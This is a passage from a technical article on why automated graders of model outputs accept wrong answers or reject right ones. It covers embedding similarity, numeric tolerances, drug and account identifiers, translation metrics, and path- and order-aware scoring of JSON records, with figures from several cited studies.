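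Frias also tested an answer-grading tool from LlamaIndex, the company behind ParseBench-2. By default, the tool accepts an answer if its cosine similarity with the reference is at least 0.8. At this threshold, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model, and accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often. The tool's own test suite contained no pair of texts with similar wording and opposite meanings, so it would not have exposed the problem.

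### Why the choice of test pairs matters

People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but change most of the words when they paraphrase it. Frias measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Natural reversals had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, and full paraphrases about 0.06.

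A naturally written test set therefore mixes differences in meaning with differences in wording. When Frias kept only the high-overlap reversals and the low-overlap paraphrases, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of configuration and task and at most 0.040 in the rest, so every model appeared to rank meaning backwards. On the balanced set, the same models' AUROC was 0.440 to 0.815. With overlap held constant, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

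Unmatched tests therefore make embeddings look worse than they are, but a grader may still receive unmatched answers. One model might write "measure INR, administer dose, note time", while another copies the reference and gets only the drug wrong. The grader must then score a right answer that shares few words with the reference and a wrong one that shares most of them. An unmatched test gives a closer estimate of how a grader built on an embedding model will perform on such answers, although a matched test shows what the model can represent. If all the correct outputs copy their wording from the same source document, the gap in overlap shrinks and cosine similarity should do better.

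*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a much larger experiment. It tested 29 embedding models on about 13,000 sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and a "foil" that resembles the original but means something else. A program made each foil by parsing a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changing one part of the graph and generating a new sentence from the changed graph. Two people checked 200 of the foils and agreed that nearly all had changed the meaning.

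The models were much worse at recognising a reversal when the correct paraphrase used different words from the original. In one of the two source datasets, the paraphrases share most of their words with the originals, and 20 of the 29 models scored above 0.9 on a combined measure of accuracy and AUROC. In the other, ChatGPT wrote freer paraphrases, and only one model scored above 0.8. LaBSE's score fell from 0.97 on the first dataset to 0.54 on the second.

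To account for overlap in wording, Frias fitted a formula that combined cosine similarity with Jaccard similarity. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.750 on the data used to fit it but only 0.533 on edits from a separate session. Switching to the embedding model with the best results in the audit gave 0.433 on those edits. The correction didn't carry over because the relation between wording and meaning differed between the two sets of texts.

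### Numbers

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, built 1,000 financial questions with two answers each, identical except for the number. For "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", the answers might give a ratio of 220 or 180. An embedding model was scored as right when the correct answer had the higher cosine similarity to the question. Accuracy averaged 54% across 13 models and 18 ways of writing numbers, compared with 50% for guessing.

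Results varied with the format of the numbers. Models averaged 62% on numbers such as 0.8, and the best single result was 74%. They averaged 50% on four-digit integers and 51.5% on numbers with one decimal place, such as 8.3, the same format as the 2.5 mg warfarin dose. One likely reason is that models split many numbers into several tokens, which obscures their size. But spelling numbers out as words helped only slightly, so this can't be the whole explanation.

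Choosing between 220 and 180 requires knowing which is larger than 200. Grading is easier, because the output only has to match the value in the reference. Another experiment by Deng and colleagues is closer to grading. They wrote 1,000 versions of a sentence about a shareholding, changing only the number, from 1 to 1,000, and compared each version with the next using one large embedding model. The similarities were close to 1, and higher than for the numbers embedded alone, because the surrounding text determined most of each vector.

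This effect would probably be at least as strong in a long record, where one changed dose sits among many unchanged fields, although none of these studies tested JSON records. An exact copy of the reference has a cosine of 1, so a changed number can still lower the score slightly. But when correct outputs vary in wording or format, a changed number may lower the score less than that harmless variation does. The shareholding test covered only neighbouring numbers, so it can't show how far a tenfold error would lower the score.

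Deng and colleagues also tried to recover the numbers from the embeddings with a linear regression, and concluded that older, smaller models stored them in a more accessible form. That conclusion is doubtful because they report adjusted $R^2$ values between 1.01 and 4.98, and a meaningful value can't exceed 1. The formula can produce such values when there are more predictors than test examples. There were roughly 300 test sentences, and most of the embeddings had far more dimensions than that.

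Models built on large language models averaged 56% in the main test, against 51% for the older type, so newer models may continue to improve. *NumColBERT* (2026) describes earlier search systems that handle numeric conditions well because they extract quantities and units in separate modules or use networks built to compare numbers.

### Names and identifiers

The best evidence on identifiers comes from semantic caches, which store answers to earlier requests and reuse one when a new request has a similar embedding. Caching resembles grading because both depend on whether two texts are interchangeable, and the requests often contain the same kinds of names and codes as tool calls.

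*SemanticALLI* (2026) gives the example of "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel", which have a cosine similarity of about 0.96. DDA and GA4 are different ways of crediting revenue to marketing channels, so a cache that treated the requests as equal would return the wrong figures. The system avoids this error by also comparing the exact names of the metrics.

*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) tested a similarity cut-off on 200 requests. Of these, 54 were paraphrases of stored requests and 146 were near misses, which had a different entity, intent or polarity or were edge cases. The cut-off alone would have accepted all 146 near misses but only 47 of the 54 paraphrases (87%). The test designers wrote the near misses to be difficult, so a cache would see a smaller share of them in ordinary use.

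In *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines*, Merchant, Bhure and colleagues (2026) found that industrial maintenance questions about the efficiency sensors of Chiller 6 and Chiller 9 had similar embeddings although they required different data. Their cache used a second model to check each match, but 9 of the 36 answers it reused still belonged to a different request. Most of the remaining errors involved requests that differed only in a machine number or sensor name.

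Larger embedding models still have this problem. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) reports errors on fine-grained queries in every model it covers, including models with seven or eight billion parameters. Some searches missed passages that contained the query's words. A standard keyword search did better on queries about specific entities but much worse on abstract ones.

### Swapped roles and negation

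If a model averaged a fixed vector for each word, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would have identical embeddings, because addition gives the same result in any order. Real models adjust token vectors for position and context, so the two embeddings differ, but often not by much. Ralev and colleagues argue that this weakness is inherent to the method, because a search model has to place a text near other texts about the same things, which pushes its embedding towards a sum of its parts and leaves little room to represent who did what to whom. They present this as an informal theorem that relies on earlier work about image and text embeddings, and they mostly test its practical consequences.

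Li and colleagues measured how often a foil scored at least as high as the paraphrase:

| Change in meaning | Foil scored at least as high |
|---|---|
| Opposite word, such as "small" for "big" | 31.0% |
| Negation | 29.2% |
| Roles swapped, such as snake and tiger | 20.8% |
| Detail removed | 10.3% |
| More general word, such as "animal" for "snake" | 8.7% |

The paraphrase scored higher in most cases. This may be acceptable to a developer who needs a rough ranking, but getting the order wrong for one role swap in five is a high error rate for checking individual records. The warfarin record with "Ana Ruiz" as the drug contains this kind of swap, although the unusual combination might make it easier to detect.

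The embeddings do contain information about roles. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) found that simple linear classifiers could read the subject, verb and object with high accuracy from the embeddings of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. Cosine similarity makes poor use of this information because it adds up the contributions of all dimensions without distinguishing between them. If topic affects most of the dimensions and role affects only a few combinations of them, two sentences with swapped roles still agree on most of the sum. Cosine similarity can also be low between vectors that carry similar information. In two of the models that Nastase and Merlo studied, the averaged vector and the special-token vector of the same sentence were almost at right angles, yet classifiers performed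 about equally well with either.

Negation follows the same pattern. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar to the original. One of them, bge-base, gave the negation 0.96 and the paraphrase 0.88. The ninth model gave both 0.95. Over a large set of sentence pairs, the result depended on how close the paraphrase was. For pairs that human raters had scored between 0.8 and 1 for similarity, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation in 77% of cases. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation scored higher slightly more than half the time.

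Cao then gave more weight to the dimensions that had best separated paraphrases from negations in training examples. This improved the recognition of negation without changing the embedding model, which again suggests that the embeddings already contained information about negation. But the weights are specific to negation, and Cao recommends the original embeddings for other tasks.

Retraining the model has a bigger drawback, because it can make search worse. Ralev and colleagues fine-tuned four models on search data in which about a fifth of the examples were near misses with negations, swapped roles or reversed spatial relations. The models then gave clearly lower similarity scores to negations and spatial changes, but the improvement for role swaps was less clear. Search quality on other datasets fell by 8% to 9% in three models and by 40% in the fourth. A typical training run took only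 about four minutes, and longer training or a different mix of examples might change the size of the drop. A team that needs an embedding only for grading might accept worse search.

### Diagnosis names and a strict cut-off

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, had much better results with cosine similarity. They trained language models to read hospital records and return five heart diagnoses, with the reasoning for each, as JSON. Part of the reward came from BioLORD-2023, an embedding model specialised in clinical language. A diagnosis counted as correct if the cosine similarity between its name and the name of any reference diagnosis was above 0.80.

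They compared these decisions with a language model judge's verdicts on 24,896 pairs of diagnoses. The judge rated 98.0% of the diagnoses that the cosine rule accepted as correct, but the rule accepted only 58.0% of all the diagnoses that the judge rated correct (its recall). These figures imply that the rule accepted about 7,250 pairs, including 145 that the judge rated wrong, and rejected about 5,000 that the judge rated correct. The rule accepted roughly 1% of the wrong diagnoses, while the answer grader that Frias tested accepted at least 42.5% of wrong answers.

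Training didn't make the rule less reliable. Precision was 97.2% for untrained models and 98.0% after training, but it should have fallen if the models had learned to write wrong diagnoses that scored above 0.80. Tamo and colleagues describe the 145 false positives as clinical near misses, such as "Left Bundle Branch Block" against "Atrioventricular and left bundle-branch block". This is good evidence against exploitation in their setting, but the cosine rule carried only a quarter of the total reward weight, so exploiting it would have raised the reward less than if it had been the whole reward.

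The texts were very different from those in the Frias audit. A diagnosis name is short, with little surrounding text to hide a change, and rarely contains an instruction that one word could reverse. A wrong diagnosis is also usually the name of another condition, while the Frias audit deliberately included wrong texts that were almost identical to the original. In the warfarin record, the `drug` field is most like a diagnosis name, while the dose and the list of steps have little in common with one. The specialised model probably helped too, since it learned from clinical knowledge as well as general text, but a check of one embedding model can't separate its effect from that of the short names.

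The cut-off of 0.80 was strict for these names, as the low recall shows. LlamaIndex's answer grader uses the same cut-off, which is far too lenient for that task. Scores from different embedding models also fall in different ranges. In Cao's tests, the E5 models gave scores between 0.6 and 1 even to sentence pairs that people had rated as almost entirely unrelated. The cut-off of 0.77 that Mo and colleagues used for warranty repairs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what scores incorrect repairs get from the same embedding model.

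## How do wrong numbers and wrong names get through?

Checking each value separately removes the surrounding text that can keep an embedding model from detecting an error. But this requires a rule for deciding whether two values match, and the common rules all accept some wrong values or reject some right ones.

### Three ways to compare numbers

A program can compare two numbers as strings of characters, as quantities that may differ within a small tolerance, or as quantities with units. The table shows the result of each method on five outputs, with a tolerance of 1%.

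| Reference | Output | Verdict | As strings | As quantities | With units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1000 | Right | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| 5 mg | 0.005 g | Right | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| 5 mg | 5 g | Wrong | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| 19.99 | 19.90 | Wrong | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| 250 | -250 | Wrong | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

String comparison rejects all three wrong outputs, but also both right ones. Partial credit doesn't help, because the right output 1000 and the wrong output 19.90 each differ from their reference by one character in five, so both get an edit-distance similarity of 0.80. Deleting punctuation makes 1,000 equal to 1000, but it also removes the minus sign, so a refund of 250 matches a charge of 250, much as the 2.5 mg dose matched 25 mg. The comma is also ambiguous, because in Norway it marks decimals and 1,000 can mean one.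 The scorer for *norregel* (2026), a benchmark about numbers in Norwegian law, handles both Norwegian and English separators.

*SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, uses two main kinds of tolerance. For an output $x$ and a reference $x^*$, they are

$$\text{absolute: } |x-x^*|\le\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{relative: } \frac{|x-x^*|}{|x^*|}\le\tau$$

The benchmark sets a tolerance for each field. In one example, a count of 1,374,915 cells may be off by 50. A relative tolerance grows with the reference and is undefined when the reference is zero. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) switches to an absolute tolerance of 0.05 in that case. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) keeps the denominator at or above $10^{-8}$, so its 5% tolerance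 then accepts only answers within $5\times10^{-10}$ of zero.

Graders need a separate step to check units. The environmental-science grader converts both values to a common unit before comparing them, but only if both state a unit. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) gives a language model a unit-conversion tool for checking scientific answers and instructs it to accept a correct number without a unit. This is harmless in a field called `dose_mg`, where the name gives the unit, but risky in one called `dose`. The grading rules of *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a data-analysis benchmark, ignore differences in currency symbols, which, taken literally, would count $500 as a match for €500.

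### How wide should a tolerance be?

A tolerance should cover legitimate variation, such as rounding, and as little else as possible. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, estimated how far rounding could move the answers and chose the tightest of five bands, from 0.2% to 5%, that covered the effect. It then simulated 97 kinds of mistake to find out which ones would move the final answer outside the band. In one type of radiation-beam calibration, leaving out either of two required correction factors never did. An answer within a well-justified tolerance therefore doesn't prove that the model followed the procedure.

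Other tolerances are mostly a matter of convention. *ChartAgent* (2025) cites nine earlier chart papers that allow a 5% error. This is reasonable for estimating the height of a bar, but if the correct answer is the year 2008, it accepts every year from 1908 to 2108. *ChartQAPro* (2025) requires an exact match for years and keeps the 5% margin for other numbers.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge, sets a separate accepted range for each question with a numeric answer. Identifiers and counts up to 50 must match exactly, medium-sized quantities can be off by about 1%, and quantities above 10,000 can generally be off by about 5%. An earlier version of the grader rejected 8,333 as the number of UN volunteers because the reference was 8,282, but the new range accepts it. Adding ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same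 1,073 questions.

Setting the accepted range by the size of the number suits facts that sources report differently, but not an invoice, which states one exact total. On a total of 52,287.47, a 5% margin would accept errors of up to about 2,614. For medical calculations, *From Scores to Steps* (2025) replaces an earlier benchmark's 5% margin with a tolerance based on the number of decimal places in the model's answer. This is stricter, although a model might get a wider margin by giving fewer decimals.

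*CausalVerify* (2026), which tests whether models can carry out causal analyses, measured how much the choice of tolerance matters. Of the 426 analyses that ran successfully, 27.2% were marked wrong at a tolerance of 10%, but only 15.5% were at the benchmark's default of 50%. About 50 answers were therefore counted as right only because of the wider tolerance.

### An audit of four answer verifiers

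Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested verifiers by rewriting correct answers without changing their meaning. In LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, `\frac{1}{2}` and `\dfrac{1}{2}` both print one half, but in different sizes. A verifier that accepts one and rejects the other has produced a false negative, which can be identified without human judgment. Changing an integer by one, in contrast, creates an answer that is certainly wrong.

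The audit applied 43 changes to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. Of the reference answers, 2,000 were synthetic and the rest came from mathematics datasets. Two of the verifiers were the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings.

| Verifier | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
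| Cascade: text, then number, then algebra | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's default setting. Both settings rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when it was followed by a full stop or a line break, and the plain-expression setting also rejected `\dfrac{1}{2}`. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of equivalent answers. The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer, but it crashed or timed out on 12.7% of them. A training program that gave crashes and timeouts a reward of zero would still penalise correct answers.

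The percentages are based on different sets of answers, because Xin didn't count failures on forms outside a verifier's stated scope. If every verifier were scored on all 31,266 equivalent answers, the published figures imply that the string normaliser would accept about 87%, the same as the cascade, and the plain-expression setting only about 42%. The audit also can't measure how many correct answers a verifier would reject in ordinary use, because models don't produce these rewrites equally often.

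Studies of real model outputs show the same kind of mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that rule-based answer checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers the checkers accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct.

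### Why 10,001 passed for 10,000

The cascade also produced false positives. Xin gave the verifiers answers that were off by exactly one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 answers whose reference value was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference value was 10,000 or more. The other three verifiers rejected all of the wrong answers.

The cause is the cascade's relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$, or 0.01%. For an answer that is off by one,

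$$\frac{|(x^*+1)-x^*|}{|x^*|}=\frac{1}{|x^*|}\le 10^{-4} \iff |x^*|\ge 10^4$$

With a relative tolerance of 0.01%, an answer that is off by one passes once the reference reaches 10,000, where the error is exactly 0.01%. It fails at 9,999, where the error is 0.010001%. In general, an error of size $d$ passes once the reference reaches $d/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the tolerance, so an off-by-one answer passes for references of 100 or more with a 1% tolerance and 20 or more with a 5% tolerance.

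The overall false-positive rate was 16.0%, but this figure only reflects how many large numbers were in the test. The rate would be close to zero on school arithmetic and could be close to 100% for whole-number totals in company accounts. The numeric checker in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) uses the same tolerance as the cascade, and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately includes errors of this kind in its training experiments.

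A small relative tolerance is useful for rounded decimals, such as 0.66667 for two thirds, but a program can still require whole numbers to match exactly. For money, an absolute tolerance of less than one cent allows for rounding inside the computer without accepting a wrong amount. *LongDS-Bench* applies no tolerance unless the reference states one. It treats 22245.00 and 22245 as equal but rejects 0.12 for 0.125.

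### Drug names, account numbers and aliases

Some values consist of digits but aren't quantities. *Omni-R1* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that tries a numeric comparison first whenever it can interpret both answers as numbers. That works for the mathematics and chart questions in the paper's tests, but account numbers need a different rule. A relative tolerance of 0.01% would let 48210937 match 9,642 other account numbers. Even an exact numeric comparison would treat 00412 and 412 as the same code.

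Comparing identifiers as text avoids this problem, but only exact comparison is safe. Hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, differ in only three of 11 letters. Conversely, a correct alias may look nothing like the reference. Coumadin is a brand name for warfarin, while heparin is a different blood thinner. The table shows token F1 and edit-distance similarity for each value on its own, after conversion to lower case.

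| Reference | Output | Verdict | Token F1 | Edit-distance similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hydroxyzine | hydralazine | Wrong | 0 | 0.73 |
| warfarin | heparin | Wrong | 0 | 0.50 |
| warfarin | Coumadin | Right | 0 | 0.38 |
| International Business Machines | International Paper | Wrong | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| International Business Machines | IBM | Right | 0 | 0.10 |
| 48210937 | 48210931 | Wrong | 0 | 0.88 |
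| 48210937 | 48-21-09-37 | Right | 0 | 0.73 |

Edit distance scores the wrong answer above the right one for warfarin, the company and the account number. Token F1 does the same for the company and scores the two answers equally in the other pairs. Both formulas measure shared spelling, which is a poor guide to whether two names refer to the same thing. Many drug names have the same ending as others in their class, and many company names have a word in common. An abbreviation or a brand name may share almost no spelling with the full name.

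An alias list solves part of this problem. *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (2023) gives several references for each text answer and accepts an output that exactly matches any of them. If the list contains warfarin and Coumadin, Coumadin passes and heparin fails. The match has to be exact, because taking the highest similarity to any alias gives wrong names more chances to score well. The list also has to be complete, because a correct answer that uses a missing alias is marked wrong.

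Entity linking maps each name to an entry in a database, such as a drug register, and compares the entries' identifiers. Unlike an alias list, it can also use context. In a medication order, "MS" might mean morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate, and an alias list that includes it under either drug will sometimes accept the wrong one. Entity linking also makes errors, and if it links a misspelt wrong name to the right entry, it hides the mistake.

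### What a translation metric missed

A neural network trained on human ratings could in principle learn to penalize wrong names but not synonyms. COMET, a widely used translation metric, is trained this way. It converts the source sentence, the translation and a reference into embeddings, and a further network layer uses them to predict how a person would rate the translation.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested COMET by selecting the translations it scored highest. For each sentence $x$, a translation model wrote a set $C$ of 100 candidates. COMET's score $u$ compared each candidate $h$ with every candidate $h'$, treating $h'$ as a reference, and the program chose the candidate with the highest average:

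$$\hat y=\arg\max_{h\in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h'\in C}u(x,h,h')$$

One chosen translation gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left a band, and another changed President Tebboune's name to "Tebboene". Amrhein and Sennrich checked the mismatches by hand and found that 7.2% of numbers were wrong in translations chosen with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% in those chosen with the 2021 version. The rate was 4.4% with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++, a measure based mainly on shared character sequences.

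COMET did much better in an earlier test, where it usually scored a correct translation higher than one with swapped numbers. Among 100 candidates, however, many other differences in wording also affect the score. Amrhein and Sennrich altered good translations and compared them with human references. Changing a number lowered the COMET score by 0.068 on average, compared with 0.123 for a person's name and 0.360 for a random noun. They then retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples of wrong numbers and names, which made it more sensitive to these errors but didn't remove the weakness. Their experiments covered only German and English.

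Later metrics did better. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) compares good translations with wrong ones in 146 language pairs. One category covers wrong numbers, names, dates and units, as well as nonsense words. In this category, the 2020 version of COMET scored the good translation higher about 51% of the time on average, BLEU 29%, and the best version of MetricX, another learned metric, 86%. When Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) ran *ACES* again, the best new version of MetricX reached 88%. The two years should be compared with some care, because the figures for COMET-22 work out to 73% in 2022 and 56% in 2023.

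Even the newer metrics depend on the wording of the reference. In the hardest *ACES* test of names and numbers, the wrong translation copies the reference except for one name or number, while the good one uses very different wording. Metrics that use a reference lost more accuracy on these pairs than metrics that compare the translation only with the source. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) found a related problem with a metric that uses no reference. Some translation systems that scored high on it still often made one person in a text appear to be two.

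*ACES* also tested KG-BERTScore, which adds a score for matching named entities to a general similarity score, using a knowledge graph to find the entities. KG-BERTScore ranked first overall in 2022. But in 2023, in the category that includes wrong numbers and names, it did no better than CometKiwi, a learned metric with no entity score. Both preferred the good translation in about 73% of pairs. The category includes many errors that entity matching can't detect, so this is a weak test of entity matching. How the scores are combined may also matter, because in a weighted sum a high similarity score can outweigh a mismatched name.

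## How do misplaced values and wrong orderings get through?

A list of the right values is not yet a right record, because each value must also belong to the right person, item or step. Suppose a hospital ward stores two medication orders:

```json
{"Ana Ruiz":{"drug":"warfarin","dose_mg":2.5},
 "Ben Cole":{"drug":"metformin","dose_mg":500}}
```

Suppose one patient is prescribed 2.5 mg of warfarin and another 500 mg of metformin. If a model writes each order under the other patient's name, both patients get the wrong medicine. The output has the same 12 tokens as the reference in a different order, so token F1 is 1.00 and ROUGE-L is 0.67. The output would also pass a check on dose ranges, because both doses are normal for their drugs. That check would catch the error only if the model had swapped the drug names without their doses.

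### Whole records under the wrong parent

*Right Values, Wrong Places* tested how often language models make this mistake when they have nothing to look up or infer. Each test gave a model 48 flat records to write into a nested JSON hierarchy. Every record had four content fields, such as a city and a street, and several grouping fields that stated where it belonged. A simple program can do this job, so each test has one correct answer, and a misplaced value can't come from misreading a document.

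Value preservation is the share of reference values found anywhere in the output, and binding accuracy is the share found at the correct path. Each output value can match only one reference value, and types must agree, so the text "123" doesn't match the number 123. When the two patients' orders are swapped, value preservation is 1 and binding accuracy is 0. Value preservation resembles an unordered overlap score such as token F1 because it ignores where a value appears, but it counts whole values instead of words and doesn't penalise extra text.

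The team ran six open-weight models on 24 tests for each of three hierarchies. The main hierarchy had five levels, the second had two levels, and the third had five levels with a different branching pattern. The first two number columns refer to the main hierarchy:

| Model | Value preservation | Binding accuracy | Solved, main | Solved, two-level | Solved, other five-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
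| Qwen3.5 4B | 86.0% | 53.1% | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92.6% | 83.5% | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 95.8% | 66.5% | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 97.2% | 53.4% | 1 | 22 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.7% | 99.6% | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9% | 99.9% | 23 | 24 | 12 |

Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place, and solved one of 24 tests. A score that ignores paths would rank it above Qwen3.5 9B, which kept fewer values but placed far more of them correctly.

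The two largest models nearly closed the gap on the main hierarchy and solved every two-level test. On the other five-level hierarchy, they still failed half the tests, although both placed 98.0% of the values correctly. One misplaced record out of 48 lowers the score by 2.1 percentage points, so a model that misplaced about one record per test would average 98%. These averages also exclude truncated and invalid outputs, which count only as unsolved tests.

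A shorter test would have missed most of the misplaced values. With 16 records, the smaller models correctly placed nearly all the values they kept and solved 10 to 20 of the 24 tests. With 32 records, they still kept over 91% of the values but placed only 74% to 83% correctly.

Misplaced values usually moved with the rest of their record. In a larger set of outputs from related experiments, the team found 31,577 misplaced values and could trace 80.8% of them to a single source record. Of the traced values, 98.6% had moved with every other field of their record, so whole-record moves account for at least 79.7% of all misplaced values. The team counted 6,293 whole-record moves, whereas about 0.06 would be expected if fields moved independently. Checks that compare the fields of one record with each other will therefore rarely detect a misplacement.

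Of those moves, 4,808 put the record outside the intended hierarchy. This can happen when the model closes a group too early and writes the next group at a higher level, or fails to close one and nests the next inside it. The other 1,485 put the record at a valid path that belonged to another record, which is harder to notice because the hierarchy looks correct. In a related test, when Qwen3.5 9B left a record out, another complete record occupied its place 91% of the time. The two records' paths usually differed in just one identifier.

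The team fixed the problem in this setting by sorting the input records into the order of the target hierarchy and having the model write each record as a separate entry labelled with its full path. With both changes, three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters solved all 48 new tests, whereas none solved more than three without them. But sorting requires knowing where each record belongs, and a model that reads invoices or medical notes has to work that out first. The team didn't measure how often misplacement occurs in that harder task.

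### Scores that include the path

Researchers have long known that word overlap is a poor test of a generated table, so *STRUC-BENCH* (Tang, Zong and colleagues, 2023) scored content and format separately. Its string-similarity score for content correlated at only 0.11 with human ratings, compared with 0.53 for GPT-3.5 as judge. But if the content score ignores position and the format score counts rows and columns, a table with two swapped cells still gets full marks on both.

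Zhao and colleagues instead join each value to its position. Their measure, content semantic accuracy, turns every leaf into a triple $(p,k,v)$, where $p$ is the path from the root, $k$ the field name and $v$ the value. If $\Omega$ is the output's set of triples and $\Omega^*$ the reference's, the score is their Jaccard similarity:

$$\mathrm{CSA}=\frac{|\Omega\cap\Omega^*|}{|\Omega\cup\Omega^*|}$$

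This measure gave 0.566 to the CSV table with the split balance, which BLEU scored at 0.957. In the affected row, the reference has five cells and the output has six. Only the month and the price, which come before the split, still match. If the extra cell counts, the two versions of the row contain nine distinct triples, two of which match, so the row scores 0.22. BLEU falls much less because nearly all the words are still in the same order.

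One wrong value in a record with $n$ leaves gives a score of $(n-1)/(n+1)$, because the union includes both the wrong value and the correct one it replaced. The warfarin record with a dose of 25 scores 5/7, or 0.71. In a record with 1,000 leaves, the same error gives 0.998, so even with the path added, a serious mistake in a long record barely lowers the score.

The score can also be far too harsh on tables, because their paths contain row and column numbers. If a model leaves out the first row of a ten-row table, the other nine rows move up by one. Every cell then has the wrong path, and the score is close to zero unless neighbouring rows share values. Zhao and colleagues accept this penalty because web services often look up data by position, but it is much too large for a table that people search by name.

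Their second measure is normalised tree edit distance. It treats the output and the reference as trees and counts the fewest insertions, deletions and renamings of nodes that turn one tree into the other. If $|T|$ is the number of nodes in a tree, then

$$\mathrm{NTED}=1-\frac{\mathrm{TED}(T,T^*)}{\max(|T|,|T^*|)}$$

A missing row now lowers the score only for the nodes in that row, because later rows can still match. But every edit counts equally, whatever it changes, and the order of each node's children matters. The warfarin record has 12 nodes, counting the root, keys, values and list. Changing the dose to 25 renames one node and gives a score of 0.92. Listing the drug before the patient is harmless, but it takes four edits and gives 0.67 unless the parser sorts the keys first.

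Ordinary tree edit distances treat either all siblings as ordered or all as unordered, so they can't represent JSON's mixture of unordered keys and ordered lists. *JEDI* (Hütter, Augsten and colleagues, 2022) introduced an edit distance that handles both. Listing the drug before the patient doesn't change this distance, while reversing two steps of the warfarin order adds two edits.

Hütter and colleagues also had to prevent a shortcut that would make misplaced records count as small errors. Suppose two groups each contain two large records, and the output swaps one record from each group. An unrestricted edit distance can delete the nodes that hold the groups together and insert new ones around the swapped records. In an example they give, this takes eight edits however large the records are. Their distance forbids such regrouping, so a misplaced record has to be deleted and inserted again,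 which takes more edits the larger the record is. The restriction also makes the distance practical to compute, since they proved that the unrestricted problem is NP-hard, meaning no efficient algorithm is known.

### Which parts have an order?

The JSON standard defines every array as ordered, even a list of allergies. A scoring program can't determine from the syntax whether the order of a list matters, so the developer has to specify whether it does.

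Drchal (2026), in *Object Aligner*, built a scoring library in which the schema contains this choice for each list. For an unordered list, the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of output and reference items with the highest total similarity. For an ordered list, the program considers only pairings that never cross, using the same kind of dynamic programming as the longest common subsequence. In both cases the score is the total similarity of the pairs divided by the number of pairs plus the numbers of missing and extra items. If items either match fully or not at all, the ordered score for $m$ output items and $n$ reference items is

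$$\frac{L}{m+n-L}$$

where $L$ is the length of the longest common subsequence. The next table shows Drchal's results for a list of four items, along with exact match and Kendall's τ, which is the share of item pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Output | Ordered score | Unordered score | Exact match | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
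| Two neighbours swapped | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Fully reversed | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| One item dropped | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

In a larger test with 4,639 pairs, the unordered score stayed at 1.00 whenever only the order changed. Kendall's τ compares two orderings of the same items, so Drchal set it to zero whenever an item was missing or extra. The ordered score gave partial credit for both kinds of error, but it averaged 0.84 when one item was dropped and 0.74 when two neighbours were swapped. ROUGE-L has the same bias, scoring a deleted field higher than a moved one. This bias may suit some plans, but in a ranking of search results a missing item can matter more than two neighbours in the wrong order.

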